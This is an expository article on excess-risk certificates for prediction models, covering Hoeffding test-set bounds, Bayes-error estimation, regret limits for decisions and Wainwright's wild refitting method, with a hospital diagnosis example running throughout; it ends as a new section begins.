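# Excess-risk certificates for deep learning models and their use in high-stakes decisions

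## What a risk certificate states

An excess-risk certificate is an upper limit, computed from data, on how much worse a trained prediction model performs than the best possible predictor for the same task. The limit can be wrong, but the method keeps the probability of that below a level the analyst picks in advance, often 5%. Certificates come from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how to draw conclusions about unseen cases from a finite set of examples. They have attracted new interest since *Wild refitting for black box prediction* (Wainwright, 2025) showed how to compute one by retraining a model on deliberately perturbed labels. This method, called wild refitting, needs no knowledge of how the model works inside, which makes it attractive for deep neural networks.

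All the definitions use one example. A hospital has a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure has set using past cases. The network takes a scan x and returns f(x), an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the patient has a particular disease. Some weeks later, a biopsy determines the case's label y, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise.

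### Loss, risk and excess risk

A loss measures how bad one prediction was. Squared loss, (y − f(x))², suits an estimated probability. If the network estimates a 0.9 probability of illness, the loss is 0.01 if the patient turns out to be ill and 0.81 if the patient is healthy. A hospital that only wants a yes or a no can round the estimate to 0 or 1 and use a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Both losses stay between 0 and 1, and the calculations below depend on that.

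The risk of the network, R(f), is its expected loss on a new patient from a given population. When the loss counts errors, the risk is the error rate. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that the true error rate is not observable because the distribution of future cases is unknown. The hospital can compute the average loss over cases it already has. If those cases were used to train the network, this average is the training error.

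R(f) is the risk of one particular network, f. Cross-validation, a common way of testing models by repeatedly splitting the data, instead aims to estimate the risk averaged over all the training sets the hospital might have collected. Wainwright wants R(f), and so does the hospital, because f is the network it will run.

The best possible predictor, f*, is the rule with the lowest possible risk on the population. *Introduction to supervised learning* (Bach, 2020) gives the standard construction, which picks the prediction with the lowest expected loss for each input. Under squared loss, that prediction is the share of patients with a given scan who have the disease. If the share is 30%, the best prediction is 0.3, and its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. No amount of training data or computing power can reduce the expected loss for that scan below 0.21, because the image does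 not contain whatever separates the 30% from the rest. The average of this unavoidable loss over all scans is the irreducible risk, R(f*). It is zero only if the input completely determines the label, which is rare in medicine because the label may depend on things the scanner never recorded, and the experts who assign labels sometimes disagree.

Excess risk is what remains after subtracting it:

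E(f) = R(f) − R(f*)

Excess risk is never negative, because no rule has a lower expected loss than f*. Under squared loss, it equals the average squared distance between the network's estimate and the true chance. For the scan above, a network that answers 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25, which is 0.04 more than the best possible, and (0.5 − 0.3)² is also 0.04.

### The generalization gap is a different quantity

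People often confuse excess risk with the generalization gap, which is the risk minus the training error. The vocabulary does not help. Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, notes that researchers use "generalization error" both for the error rate on new cases and for the difference between that rate and the training error rate. ("Irreducible error" is another trap. Rosasco, in *Learning bounds for ERM*, uses it for the distance between the best model in a chosen class and the best possible predictor, which is a part of the excess risk.)

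A model can have a large generalization gap and a small excess risk, or the reverse. Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients have the disease and the best possible predictor misclassifies 7% of all patients. A network that has memorized its training cases might have a training error of zero and a true error rate of 8%, which gives it a generalization gap of 8 points and an excess risk of only 1 point. A rule that ignores the scan and labels every patient healthy errs on about 20% of the training cases and 20% of new ones, so its gap is roughly zero, but its excess risk is 13 points.

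Hsu describes a real counterpart to the memorizing network, a nearest-neighbour classifier from work with Belkin and Mitra. It fits every training label perfectly, yet under some regularity conditions its error rate approaches the best possible as the data grow. Its excess risk goes to zero while its generalization gap settles at the irreducible risk. So a small gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good model.

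### The form of a certificate

Every certificate has the same form:

P( true value ≤ U(data) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The true value is a risk or an excess risk. U is a procedure that computes a number, the certificate, from data. The failure probability δ is the largest allowed probability that the certificate is below the true value.

The probability in this formula comes from the draw of the data. If the hospital tests a finished network on a fresh batch of patients, the network, the population and the true risk are already fixed, and U is random only because it depends on the batch. A different 10,000 patients would have given a different U, and U would be below the true risk for at most a fraction δ of the possible batches. If the certificate comes from the training data instead, the network also depends on the draw, so the true risk varies too. The probability 1 − δ therefore applies to the procedure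 for computing U, not to the single value it produced. In *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues compare this to a bet that the one data set the user sees is not among the bad ones.

U is also an upper limit, not an estimate. A certificate of 9% is compatible with a true error rate of 8% or 2%. The difference between the certificate and the true value is its looseness, and the guarantee does not limit it. Always reporting 100% gives a valid certificate on any error rate, at any δ, without any data. Bounds too high to rule anything out are called vacuous. Bach's example is a bound above 1 for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, concede that certificates will not impress anyone until their values come close to the error rates on test data.

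### A certificate from 10,000 held-out scans

The simplest certificate that isn't trivial needs one finished network and n held-out cases, meaning labelled cases that played no part in training. Write R̂(f) for the network's average loss on them. If the cases are independent draws from the population and every loss lies between 0 and 1, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives, for any t > 0,

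P( R(f) − R̂(f) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

The proof uses the shortfall on each case, which is the true risk minus the loss on that case. Markov's inequality, applied to the exponential of λ times the summed shortfalls, bounds the probability by exp(−λnt) times the expectation of that exponential. Because the cases are independent, this expectation is a product of n expectations, one per case. Each is at most exp(λ²/8) because each loss lies between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 4t minimizes the bound, giving exp(−2nt²).

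To get a certificate, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, so the margin is the square root of 3.00/20,000, or about 1.2 percentage points. If the network is wrong on 800 of the 10,000 scans, the observed error rate is 8% and the certified upper bound on the risk is 9.2%. With 100 scans, the margin would be 12 points. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a two-sided version, which also limits how far the risk can lie below the observed average. It replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which raises the margin for 10,000 scans to 1.4 points.

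The calculation does not use the network's architecture or its number of weights. It assumes that the cases are drawn independently from the population the network will serve, so ten scans of the same patient do not count as ten independent cases. Langford calls independence the only assumption in his framework that nobody can verify.

The result limits the excess risk only crudely, through its limit on the risk, since E(f) can't be larger than R(f). If the best possible predictor errs on 7% of patients and the network's excess risk is 1 point, a certificate of 9.2% shows only that the excess risk is at most 9.2 points. A tighter limit requires information about R(f*), which the held-out scans don't directly provide. Each scan appears once, with one label, so the hospital never sees what share of patients with that exact scan are ill.

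The training error cannot replace the error on the 10,000 scans in this formula, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network fixed before the cases arrive, and training searches a vast number of possible networks for one that does well on exactly these cases. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes an extreme example, in which an image-recognition network called Inception was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, after the labels had been replaced with random ones. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, which is about what guessing achieves. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 the Hoeffding margin is about half a percentage point, so the formula would have certified an error rate of at most about 0.5% for a network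 that was wrong on about 90% of the test images.

### Why opaque models are hard to certify

The classical fix is to widen the margin to account for the search over models. If training picks one of K possible models, an analyst can set the failure probability of each model's bound to δ/K, and then all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin becomes √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)), which stays small when K is moderate. For a thousand models and 10,000 cases, it is 2.2 points, even if the analyst chooses among the models after seeing the data.

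For a deep network, the formula gives a bound too large to be useful. The version of Inception that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 1,649,402 weights. If each weight uses 32 bits, K is 2 to the power of about 53 million, and with 50,000 training images the upper bound on the error rate is 1,900%.

Theorists have subtler measures of how rich a class of models is. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For common networks, the known limit on it grows roughly with the number of layers times the number of weights, and Gerchinovitz and colleagues report that the resulting bound exceeds 1 in many practical settings. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random labels. Zhang and colleagues found that networks can match them perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is near its maximum and the bound is again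 vacuous. All of these measures require the analyst to know the model class. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Perturbing the Derivative*, start from the case where the analyst lacks that knowledge and has only black-box access, meaning they can run a model or its training procedure but can't see how it works inside.

With the true labels and the usual training aids, the same Inception network classified about 89% of the test images correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly concludes from the random-label experiments that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks fail on new cases. Newer bounds that also use the data are much tighter. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, certify an error rate of at most 0.3 for a large image model whose measured error is 0.2. Göring,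 Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, give a bound within 8 percentage points of the test error on CIFAR-10, though they have to retrain the network with parts of the data left out. Both results bound the total risk, including the irreducible part.

Held-out testing works on any model, however opaque, but it uses scans that the network could otherwise have learned from. It would therefore be appealing to have a method that uses all the data for training, treats the network as a black box and still bounds the excess risk by itself.

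Suppose a vendor offers the hospital such a certificate, with a bound of 0.02 at δ = 0.05. The bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, but that may not be its main weakness. To decide whether to rely on it for patients, the hospital first needs to know which quantity it limits. If it limits the error rate, the network makes the wrong call on at most 2 patients in 100. If it limits the excess risk, the network may be wrong on 9 in 100 or on 40, depending on how much the scans reveal about the disease. The hospital also needs to know which population the certificate covers. The guarantees of Wainwright and of Hu and Simchi-Levi are for fixed design, which means they cover new outcomes at the scans already in the training data, whereas the next patient brings a new scan. The bound may also be loose. The true value could be 0.019 or 0.001, and a competitor's network with a certificate of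 0.6 might be the better one.

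## What a small excess risk says about decisions, and what it leaves out

If the vendor's 0.02 limits the excess risk, the network's total risk still depends on how good the best possible predictor is:

R(f) = R(f*) + E(f)

A network certified to be within 1 percentage point of f* may misdiagnose up to 16% of patients if f* misdiagnoses 15%, but at most 3% if f* misdiagnoses 2%.

Under squared loss, the irreducible risk is the expected conditional variance of the label, as *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) notes. This noise variance measures how much labels vary among cases with the same input, averaged over all inputs. For a yes-or-no label that is positive with probability p at a given input, the variance is p(1 − p), which gives the earlier figure of 0.21 for the scan with a 30% chance of disease. To limit total risk,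 the hospital needs an upper limit on the noise variance as well as the excess-risk certificate. If each of these two limits fails with probability at most 2.5%, their sum bounds the total risk with probability at least 95%.

The irreducible risk also depends on the input. f* is the best rule that uses only the scan. If the hospital adds a blood test to the input, the risk of the new f* is no higher and may be much lower. A radiologist who also knows the patient's history can do better than the f* for scans.

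### Why the irreducible risk is hard to pin down

An upper limit on R(f*) is easy to get because no rule has lower risk than f*, so a test-set upper bound on any model's risk also applies to R(f*). With 800 errors on 10,000 scans, R(f*) is at most 9.2%. But the hospital already has 9.2% as a limit on the network's risk, and adding an excess-risk certificate to it gives a worse limit. The sum is useful only if the test was of a different model, such as last year's, and the new network hasn't been tested.

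A lower limit on R(f*) would be more valuable, because the hospital could subtract it from the tested error to limit the excess risk. Ordinary data can't supply one without further assumptions. Imagine a population in which every scan is unique. In one version, each patient's disease status is a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with the scan, so R(f*) is 50%. In the other, somebody tossed a coin for every possible scan long ago and wrote down the results, and each patient's status is whatever the list gives for that scan. A rule that follows the list is never wrong, so R(f*) is zero. Either way, a data set with one label per scan looks like a run of coin tosses. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved a general result of this kind: without conditions on the population, there is no guaranteed rate at which an estimate of the irreducible risk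 approaches the truth. (Bayes error is the usual name for the irreducible risk when the loss counts mistakes.)

Every estimator of the irreducible error rests on some assumption, usually that similar inputs have similar outcomes. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) estimates the irreducible error rate directly from training data and proves a central limit theorem for the estimate, which gives approximate error bars for large samples. For squared loss, the classical method pairs cases with nearly the same input. Their labels differ mostly because of noise, so half the squared difference between the labels estimates the noise variance. *Improved Variance Estimation in Homoskedastic Nonparametric Random-Design Regression via a Two-Scale Approach* (Dobriban, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by using other nearby cases to cancel the trend between the two cases in a pair.

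Their error still shrinks very slowly when the input has many dimensions. With 100 input variables and a smoothness of 2 on their scale, halving the guaranteed mean squared error takes about 400 times as many cases, and a scan has far more than 100 pixels. The guarantee also contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate a numerical bound for a particular data set. It assumes that the noise variance is the same everywhere, which generally fails for yes-or-no labels because their variance, p(1 − p), changes with the probability p of a yes.

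### Estimates from soft labels

The irreducible error rate is easier to estimate when each case has a soft label, a probability such as a 30% chance of disease, instead of a single yes or no. On a case with probability p, the best yes-or-no rule picks the likelier answer and errs with probability min(p, 1 − p). Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, therefore estimate the irreducible error rate by averaging min(p, 1 − p) over a sample of soft labels. For three scans with 30%, 5% and 90% chances of disease, the estimate is (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.10)/3, or 15%. It can be computed without the scans or a model.

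Each term in this estimate lies between 0 and 1/2, half the range of an ordinary loss, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an explicit bound with half the usual margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) of R(f*), which is 0.7 percentage points for 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05. This bound requires the soft labels to be the true probabilities, and a hospital that already had those would have little need for the network.

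Usually, several people label the same case, and the share who answer yes stands in for p. With a single label per case, the share is always 0 or 1, so the estimated irreducible error is always 0. With two labels on a case where p is 0.5, the labels agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and split half the time, which gives 0.5. The estimate averages 0.25, but the true value is 0.5. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this method underestimates the irreducible error rate on average, by at most √(π/(2m)) with m labels per case, or about 18 percentage points with 50 labels.

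The shortfall is usually much smaller, because it shrinks quickly for cases far from 50–50, and a population with a low irreducible error rate can't contain many near-ties. Ushio and colleagues use this to derive a limit computable from m and an upper limit on R(f*). They apply it to CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two and about 50 votes per image. A Vision Transformer, a type of image network, had an error rate of 0.05% there, and the limit on the shortfall is 0.28 points, compared with 55.7 points under the earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues. Even so, 0.28 points is more than five times the network's error rate. For the hospital, with R(f*) at most 9.2%, the same formula gives 6.2 points with 50 votes per scan and 28 points with five, which is too loose to be useful.

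Underestimating R(f*) is safe in an excess-risk certificate because it makes the network look further from the best possible than it is. Suppose the hospital had several independent labels for each of its 10,000 scans and used them to estimate an irreducible error rate of 7%. Subtracting a margin of 0.7 points gives a lower limit of 6.3%. The tested error of 8% has an upper limit of 9.4%, so the excess risk is at most the difference, about 3 points, with probability at least 95%. The hospital can obtain this certificate without retraining the network. If it used the same underestimate to limit the total risk, however, the limit could be too low, and it would have to add the shortfall back.

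The votes have to be independent draws of the label itself, but the hospital's label is a biopsy result, and each patient has only one. Ten radiologists who see the scan with a 30% chance of disease might all answer "healthy" because that is more likely, and their votes would then show no uncertainty.

Votes can also show too much uncertainty, as Ishida and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. They used votes from CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each test image. The estimated irreducible error rate was above the Vision Transformer's test error in all four two-class versions they tried, which should not happen, because no model can beat f*. Two alternative test sets suggested some overfitting to the original one, but not enough to explain the result. Ishida and colleagues attribute it to a difference in how the two sets of labels were made. The original labels go back to the search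 terms that found the full-size photographs, whereas the CIFAR-10H labellers saw only versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and were less sure. When Ishida and colleagues drew the test labels from the CIFAR-10H votes too, the network's error was level with the estimate or slightly above it. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the same procedure gave a test error of 3.85% and an estimated irreducible error rate of 3.48%, so the excess risk was around 0.4 percentage points.

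A hospital could instead ask radiologists for probabilities and correct them against biopsies. Ushio and colleagues sort the cases by stated probability, fit a curve to the actual outcomes that is never allowed to decrease, and use the fitted values as soft labels. This works if the radiologists rank the scans correctly, even when their numbers are off. Calibration alone, where 30% of the patients given a "30%" turn out to be ill, isn't enough. Suppose half of all patients are ill and the scan reveals exactly which half. Answering "50%" for everyone is calibrated, but it gives an estimated irreducible error rate of 50% when the true rate is zero. With the fitted curve, the estimate is off by at most C(n^(−1/3) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where the constant C is unspecified. If C were 1, that would be 6.4 percentage points for 10,000 scans at δ = 0.05.

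The newest estimators have the same limitation. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) estimates the best possible balanced error rate, the average of the share of ill patients missed and the share of healthy patients flagged. This measure suits rare diseases, where calling everyone healthy gives a low ordinary error rate. With true soft labels and a known share of ill patients, the margin is again 0.7 points for 10,000 cases. With distorted soft labels, the bound has an unspecified constant and grows in inverse proportion to the share of the rarer class.

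Analysts can at least test an estimator of the irreducible error rate by replacing a known share ν of the labels with coin tosses. This changes the true rate to (1 − ν)R(f*) + ν/2, and an estimator that doesn't follow the change is unreliable. Passing the test is good evidence that an estimator is reliable, but it doesn't produce a certificate.

### From excess risk to avoidable cost

Excess risk is more useful for judging how much errors in the network's probabilities worsen the hospital's decisions. Suppose the hospital orders a biopsy when the network's estimate q is above a threshold c, with costs scaled so that an unnecessary biopsy costs c and a missed case costs 1 − c. For a patient whose true chance of disease is p, the expected cost is (1 − p)c with a biopsy and p(1 − c) without one. The first minus the second is c − p, so a biopsy has the lower expected cost exactly when p is above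 c. The wrong choice costs |p − c| more than the right one, and this extra cost is called the regret.

The network causes a wrong choice only when p and q fall on opposite sides of c. In that case c lies between them, so |p − c| is at most |p − q|. The average of a quantity is never more than the square root of its average square, so

average regret ≤ average of |p − q| ≤ √( average of (p − q)² ) = √E(f)

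The last step holds because E(f) under squared loss is the average of (p − q)². In fixed design, Wainwright defines excess risk as this same average over the training inputs, so the inequality limits the regret of decisions about new outcomes at those inputs.

Suppose a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so c is 0.1. A patient's true chance of being ill is 14%, but the network estimates 8%, so the hospital orders no biopsy. The regret is 0.04, which is below the 0.06 gap between the true and estimated chances. If an unnecessary biopsy counts as 1 and a missed case as 9, everything is multiplied by ten, and the regret is equivalent to 0.4 unnecessary biopsies. On this scale, the vendor's certificate of 0.02 limits the average regret to 10 × √0.02, or 1.4 unnecessary biopsies per patient. This limit is uninformative when 20% of patients are ill, because giving everyone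 a biopsy would lead to only 0.8 unnecessary biopsies per patient.

For plain misclassification the threshold is one half and each mistake costs 1/2 on the scale used in the proof. An error rate counts each mistake as 1, so the limit doubles:

avoidable error rate ≤ 2√E(f)

An excess risk of 0.01 under squared loss thus allows up to 20 percentage points of avoidable classification error. For example, if every patient has a 60% chance of disease and the network predicts just under 50% for all of them, its excess risk is about 0.01. But it classifies everyone as healthy and is wrong 60% of the time, while the best rule is wrong 40% of the time.

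Because the limit on regret scales with the square root of the excess risk, a certificate that looks good can guarantee little. To guarantee at most 2 points of avoidable error, the excess risk has to be at most 0.0001. Cutting the certificate to a quarter only halves the limit on regret, and if the certificate shrinks like 1/√n, that takes sixteen times as much data. Squared losses are also small to begin with. A network that reports 20% for every patient in the hospital's population has a total squared loss of 0.16, so a vendor's 0.02 is much less impressive than it would be on a scale that ran to 1.

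The limit is tighter if few patients are close to the threshold. Suppose no patient's true chance is within h of c. A wrong choice then requires |p − q| to be at least h, so the regret is at most (p − q)²/h, and the average regret is at most E(f)/h, without a square root. With h = 0.3, an excess risk of 0.01 allows up to 6.7 points of avoidable error instead of 20. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe study such low-noise populations in *Large margin classifiers*. But the hospital can't observe the true chances, so it would have to justify h on medical grounds.

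### Other losses and larger decisions

Developers rarely train a network to minimize its error rate directly, because the error rate changes in jumps and gives the training procedure no direction to follow. They minimize a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved a general relation for any nonnegative surrogate:

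ψ( excess error rate ) ≤ excess surrogate risk

The function ψ depends on the surrogate, and Shen, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a recipe for computing it for the usual convex ones. Code the labels as −1 and 1. Take the loss at a score of zero and subtract the lowest expected loss that any score can achieve when one label has probability (1 + θ)/2. For squared loss these are 1 and 1 − θ², so ψ(θ) = θ², and inverting it produces the square root. (Squared distances are four times as large with this coding as on the 0-to-1 scale, which accounts for the factor of 2.)

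Many classifiers train on cross-entropy, which penalizes a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome. For this loss, ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, so an excess risk of 0.01 allows up to 14 percentage points of avoidable error. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has ψ(θ) = θ, so the same excess risk allows at most 1 point. But its best possible score shows only which label is more likely, so it can't support a decision that depends on whether the probability exceeds 10%. The method of Hu and Simchi-Levi also doesn't cover the hinge loss, because it assumes a smooth and strongly convex loss.

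The same reasoning extends to decisions that link many cases, which operations researchers call predict-then-optimize problems. Hu and Simchi-Levi mention pricing, inventory control and choosing a product range as areas that rely on guarantees for learned predictions. Suppose a hospital has 100 urgent appointments for 1,000 patients and gives them to those with the highest chances of disease, as estimated by a network. Its list and the ideal list differ in at most 200 patients, 100 on each. The network's estimates for the hospital's list add up to at least as much as its estimates for the ideal list, so the average number of ill patients missed by not using the ideal list is at most the sum of the network's errors on those 200. With an excess risk of 0.01, the squared errors of all 1,000 patients add up to 10, and the errors of any 200 add up to at most √(200 × 10), or about 45. The hospital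 might therefore see up to about 45 fewer ill patients on average than with the ideal list.

This works because the benefit of an appointment is proportional to the chance of disease. Stocking decisions often depend on how high demand might go in a bad week, but a small excess risk under squared loss only shows that the model predicts average demand well.

### Which decisions need which number

The excess risk is enough to decide when to stop improving a model. If the certificate is 0.0001, no larger network, longer training or extra data of the same kind can remove more than 2 points of error. Ushio and colleagues give this as a main reason to estimate the best possible performance, since training large models is expensive. But a larger certificate, such as 0.02, doesn't show that the model can be improved, because the bound may be loose. When the excess risk is small and the tested error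 is still high, the hospital should spend its money on better inputs, such as a second type of scan.

Excess risk is also enough when someone must act on the scan alone. In an emergency with no time for another test, a rule with low excess risk is close to the best the hospital can do, even if it is often wrong.

There are usually alternatives to the model, such as a biopsy, a specialist or a follow-up visit, so whether to rely on it depends on its total risk. Suppose every patient's scan corresponds to a 40% chance of disease and the network correctly reports 40% each time. Its excess risk is zero, but if the hospital rounds 40% down to "healthy" and sends everyone home, it misses every ill patient. A test on a few hundred labelled scans would reveal an error rate of about 40%, though an overall rate doesn't show whether a model does much worse for some group of patients.

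## Bounding excess risk by retraining on perturbed labels

Wild refitting bounds the excess risk by measuring how strongly a training procedure fits noise. An analyst adds artificial noise to the model's predictions, retrains on these noisy labels and measures how far the new predictions move towards them. If the predictions move only a little, the original model probably fitted little of the real noise in its training labels.

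Wainwright worked this out for squared loss in fixed design. Each label is y_i = f*(x_i) + w_i, where the noise w_i is zero on average. For the scan with a 30% chance of disease, f* is 0.3, and the noise is 0.7 if the patient is ill and −0.3 otherwise. The excess risk E(f) is the average of (f(x_i) − f*(x_i))² over the n training inputs.

### From excess risk to optimism

The model's residual on a training case, y_i − f(x_i), equals w_i − (f(x_i) − f*(x_i)). Squaring both sides, averaging over the cases and subtracting the average of w_i² gives an exact identity:

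E(f) = Ê(f) + 2 Opt(f), with Opt(f) = (1/n) Σ w_i (f(x_i) − f*(x_i))

Ê(f) is the empirical excess risk, the training loss of f minus that of f*. It can be negative because training fits f to these particular labels. Opt(f), the optimism, is positive when the model's errors tend to have the same sign as the noise, for example when it predicts too high a chance of disease for patients who happened to be ill.

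Both terms contain f*, so the analyst can't compute either. Ê(f) is often easy to bound. If the procedure picks the model with the lowest training loss from some class, and the class contains f*, then Ê(f) is at most zero and E(f) is at most 2 Opt(f). (If the class doesn't contain f*, the analyst needs the average of w_i² and again has to estimate the irreducible risk.) The analyst still has to bound the optimism, Opt(f).

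### The procedure

Wild refitting replaces the unknown optimism with one that the analyst can compute:

1. Train the model on the original labels to get f.
2. Choose a pilot predictor p, which is a stand-in for f*, and compute the residuals e_i = y_i − p(x_i). The simplest pilot is f itself.
3. Toss a fair coin for each case to get a sign ε_i, which is +1 or −1.
4. Make new labels f(x_i) + ρ ε_i e_i, where the noise scale ρ is a positive number.
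5. Run the same training procedure on the original inputs with the new labels to get the refitted model f_ρ.
6. Compute the wild optimism, Opt_ρ = (1/n) Σ ε_i e_i (f_ρ(x_i) − f(x_i)).

Suppose the network predicts from a scan that a patient has a 30% chance of disease, and the patient is ill. With f as the pilot, the residual is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the coin gives a minus sign and ρ is 1, the new label is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A diagnosis can only be 0 or 1, so to train on labels like this one, the procedure has to accept arbitrary numbers.

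The wild optimism has the same form as the true optimism but uses only known quantities. The residual replaces the noise, f_ρ replaces f, and f replaces f*. The random signs make this substitution fair. If the noise is symmetric, so that +0.5 is as likely as −0.5, randomly flipping its signs produces an equally likely set of noise values. The original training did not use these signs, so f does not depend on them, just as f* does not depend on the real noise.

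Statisticians have long used sign-flipped residuals in the wild bootstrap, which approximates the variability of an estimate in large samples and usually uses many repetitions. Wild refitting needs only one set of signs, and its guarantee holds for finite samples.

Retraining also carries out a search that would otherwise require knowledge of the model class. Write ‖g − h‖ for the root-mean-square difference between two models' predictions on the training inputs. Fitting the new labels by least squares means choosing the model g in the class that minimizes

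½‖g − f‖² − ρ (1/n) Σ ε_i e_i (g(x_i) − f(x_i))

The first term is the same for all models at a given distance from f, so the refitted model is the one at its distance that follows the artificial noise most closely. Let W(r) be the largest value of (1/n) Σ ε_i e_i (g(x_i) − f(x_i)) over all models g in the class within distance r of f. Then Opt_ρ = W(‖f_ρ − f‖). One run of the training procedure therefore computes W at that distance without measuring how rich the class is.

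### The two theorems

Wainwright's first theorem compares the two optimisms. Let f† be the model that the procedure would return if the labels had no noise. Take any radius r that is at least ‖f − f†‖, and the ρ at which ‖f_ρ − f‖ = 2r. Then for any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − 4 exp(−t²),

Opt(f) ≤ Opt_ρ + (3r + ‖f† − f*‖) · 2‖w‖∞ t/√n + A

The true optimism is at most the wild optimism plus two corrections. The deviation term in the middle accounts for the chance that the signs of the noise are unfavorable. It depends on the noise only through ‖w‖∞, the size of the largest noise value, so the noise may vary from case to case and have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The pilot error A accounts for using residuals instead of the real noise. It has the same form as W(2r), with p(x_i) − f*(x_i) in place of e_i, and it should be small if the pilot is much closer to f* than the labels are.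 For a failure probability of 5%, t is about 2.1.

The distance is 2r because the proof considers every model within r of f†, and the trained model f is also within r of f†. All those models are therefore within 2r of f, so a refit at that distance covers them.

The theorem is useful only if the analyst has an upper limit on r̂ = ‖f − f†‖, which is unknown. The second theorem provides one under a stability condition, which least squares over a convex class satisfies. For any t ≥ 3, with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−t²),

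r̂² ≤ max{ W((2 + 1/t) r̂), t⁴/n } + (6‖w‖∞/t) r̂² + A

The radius appears on both sides, so this inequality rules out values of r̂ that are too large for the amount of noise the procedure can follow. For convex classes, and without the correction terms, Wainwright simplifies it to a rule that works with any ρ:

r̂ ≤ max{ ‖f_ρ − f‖, 2 Opt_ρ / ‖f_ρ − f‖ }

As ρ grows, the refitted model moves further from f, so the distance in this rule rises and the ratio falls. The limit is tightest at the ρ where the two are equal. The analyst takes their shared value as r, increases ρ until the refitted model is 2r away, and reads off the wild optimism. Each value of ρ requires retraining the model again, so in practice the method takes several runs.

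### Least squares with ten parameters

As an example, suppose ordinary least squares fits a linear model with 10 parameters to 1,000 cases, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the class contains f*. Fitting projects the labels onto a 10-dimensional space, which keeps on average 10/1,000 of the noise variance. The true excess risk is therefore about 0.01, and the radius r̂ is its square root, 0.1. The true optimism is also about 0.01 and the empirical excess risk is about −0.01, so the identity becomes 0.01 = −0.01 + 2 × 0.01.

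The residuals have a variance of about 0.99. Refitting projects the artificial noise onto the same 10-dimensional space, so the refitted model is about 0.1ρ away from f and the wild optimism is about 0.01ρ. At ρ = 1, the wild optimism nearly equals the true optimism. The first theorem requires the refitted model to be twice the radius away, or 2 × 0.1, so ρ has to be about 2, which gives a wild optimism of 0.02. This assumes the analyst knows the radius. The simplified rule gives the larger of 0.1ρ and 0.2, so the best available bound on the radius is 0.2, twice the true value. The refitted model then has to be 0.4 away, so ρ has to be 4 and the wild optimism is 0.04.

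Because the empirical excess risk is at most zero, twice the wild optimism serves as a limit on the excess risk if the analyst leaves out the corrections. With Gaussian noise, the residuals of a least-squares fit are independent of its errors, which makes it possible to calculate how often this limit is too low:

| ρ | Wild optimism | Limit on excess risk | Chance that the limit is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
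| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | about 15% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | about 2% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | about 0.15% |

The wild optimism works well here. At ρ = 2, it gives a bound that is four times the true value and holds about 98% of the time.

The guarantee is much weaker because it includes the corrections. The largest of 1,000 Gaussian noise values is about 3.4. With a failure probability of 5% and a known radius of 0.1, this makes the deviation term about 0.135, nearly seven times the wild optimism. The pilot error adds only about 0.002. The guaranteed limit on the excess risk is then about 0.31, or 0.63 with the radius of 0.2 that the analyst can compute. Someone who knows that the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 could instead use the chi-squared distribution and get a 95% limit of 0.018.

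Collecting more cases hardly changes the relative sizes of the deviation term and the wild optimism, because both shrink roughly like 1/n. Adding parameters makes the deviation term relatively smaller, because it grows only with the square root of their number, while the wild optimism grows in proportion to it. The two are about equal at 450 parameters, given many more cases than that. This scaling suits the method, which is meant for complex models.

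The second theorem's bound is worse. For the inequality to be informative, its term (6‖w‖∞/t) r̂² must be smaller than r̂², so t must be above 20. But then the t⁴/n term is above 160, while the true squared radius is 0.01. Measuring the labels in other units helps, but not nearly enough. The simplified rule omits these terms and is a good approximation in this example, but the theorem doesn't justify it.

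### Curves, moving bodies and noisy images

Wainwright tested the method on problems where f* was known, so the true excess risk was available for comparison. All the tests used the wild optimism without the corrections.

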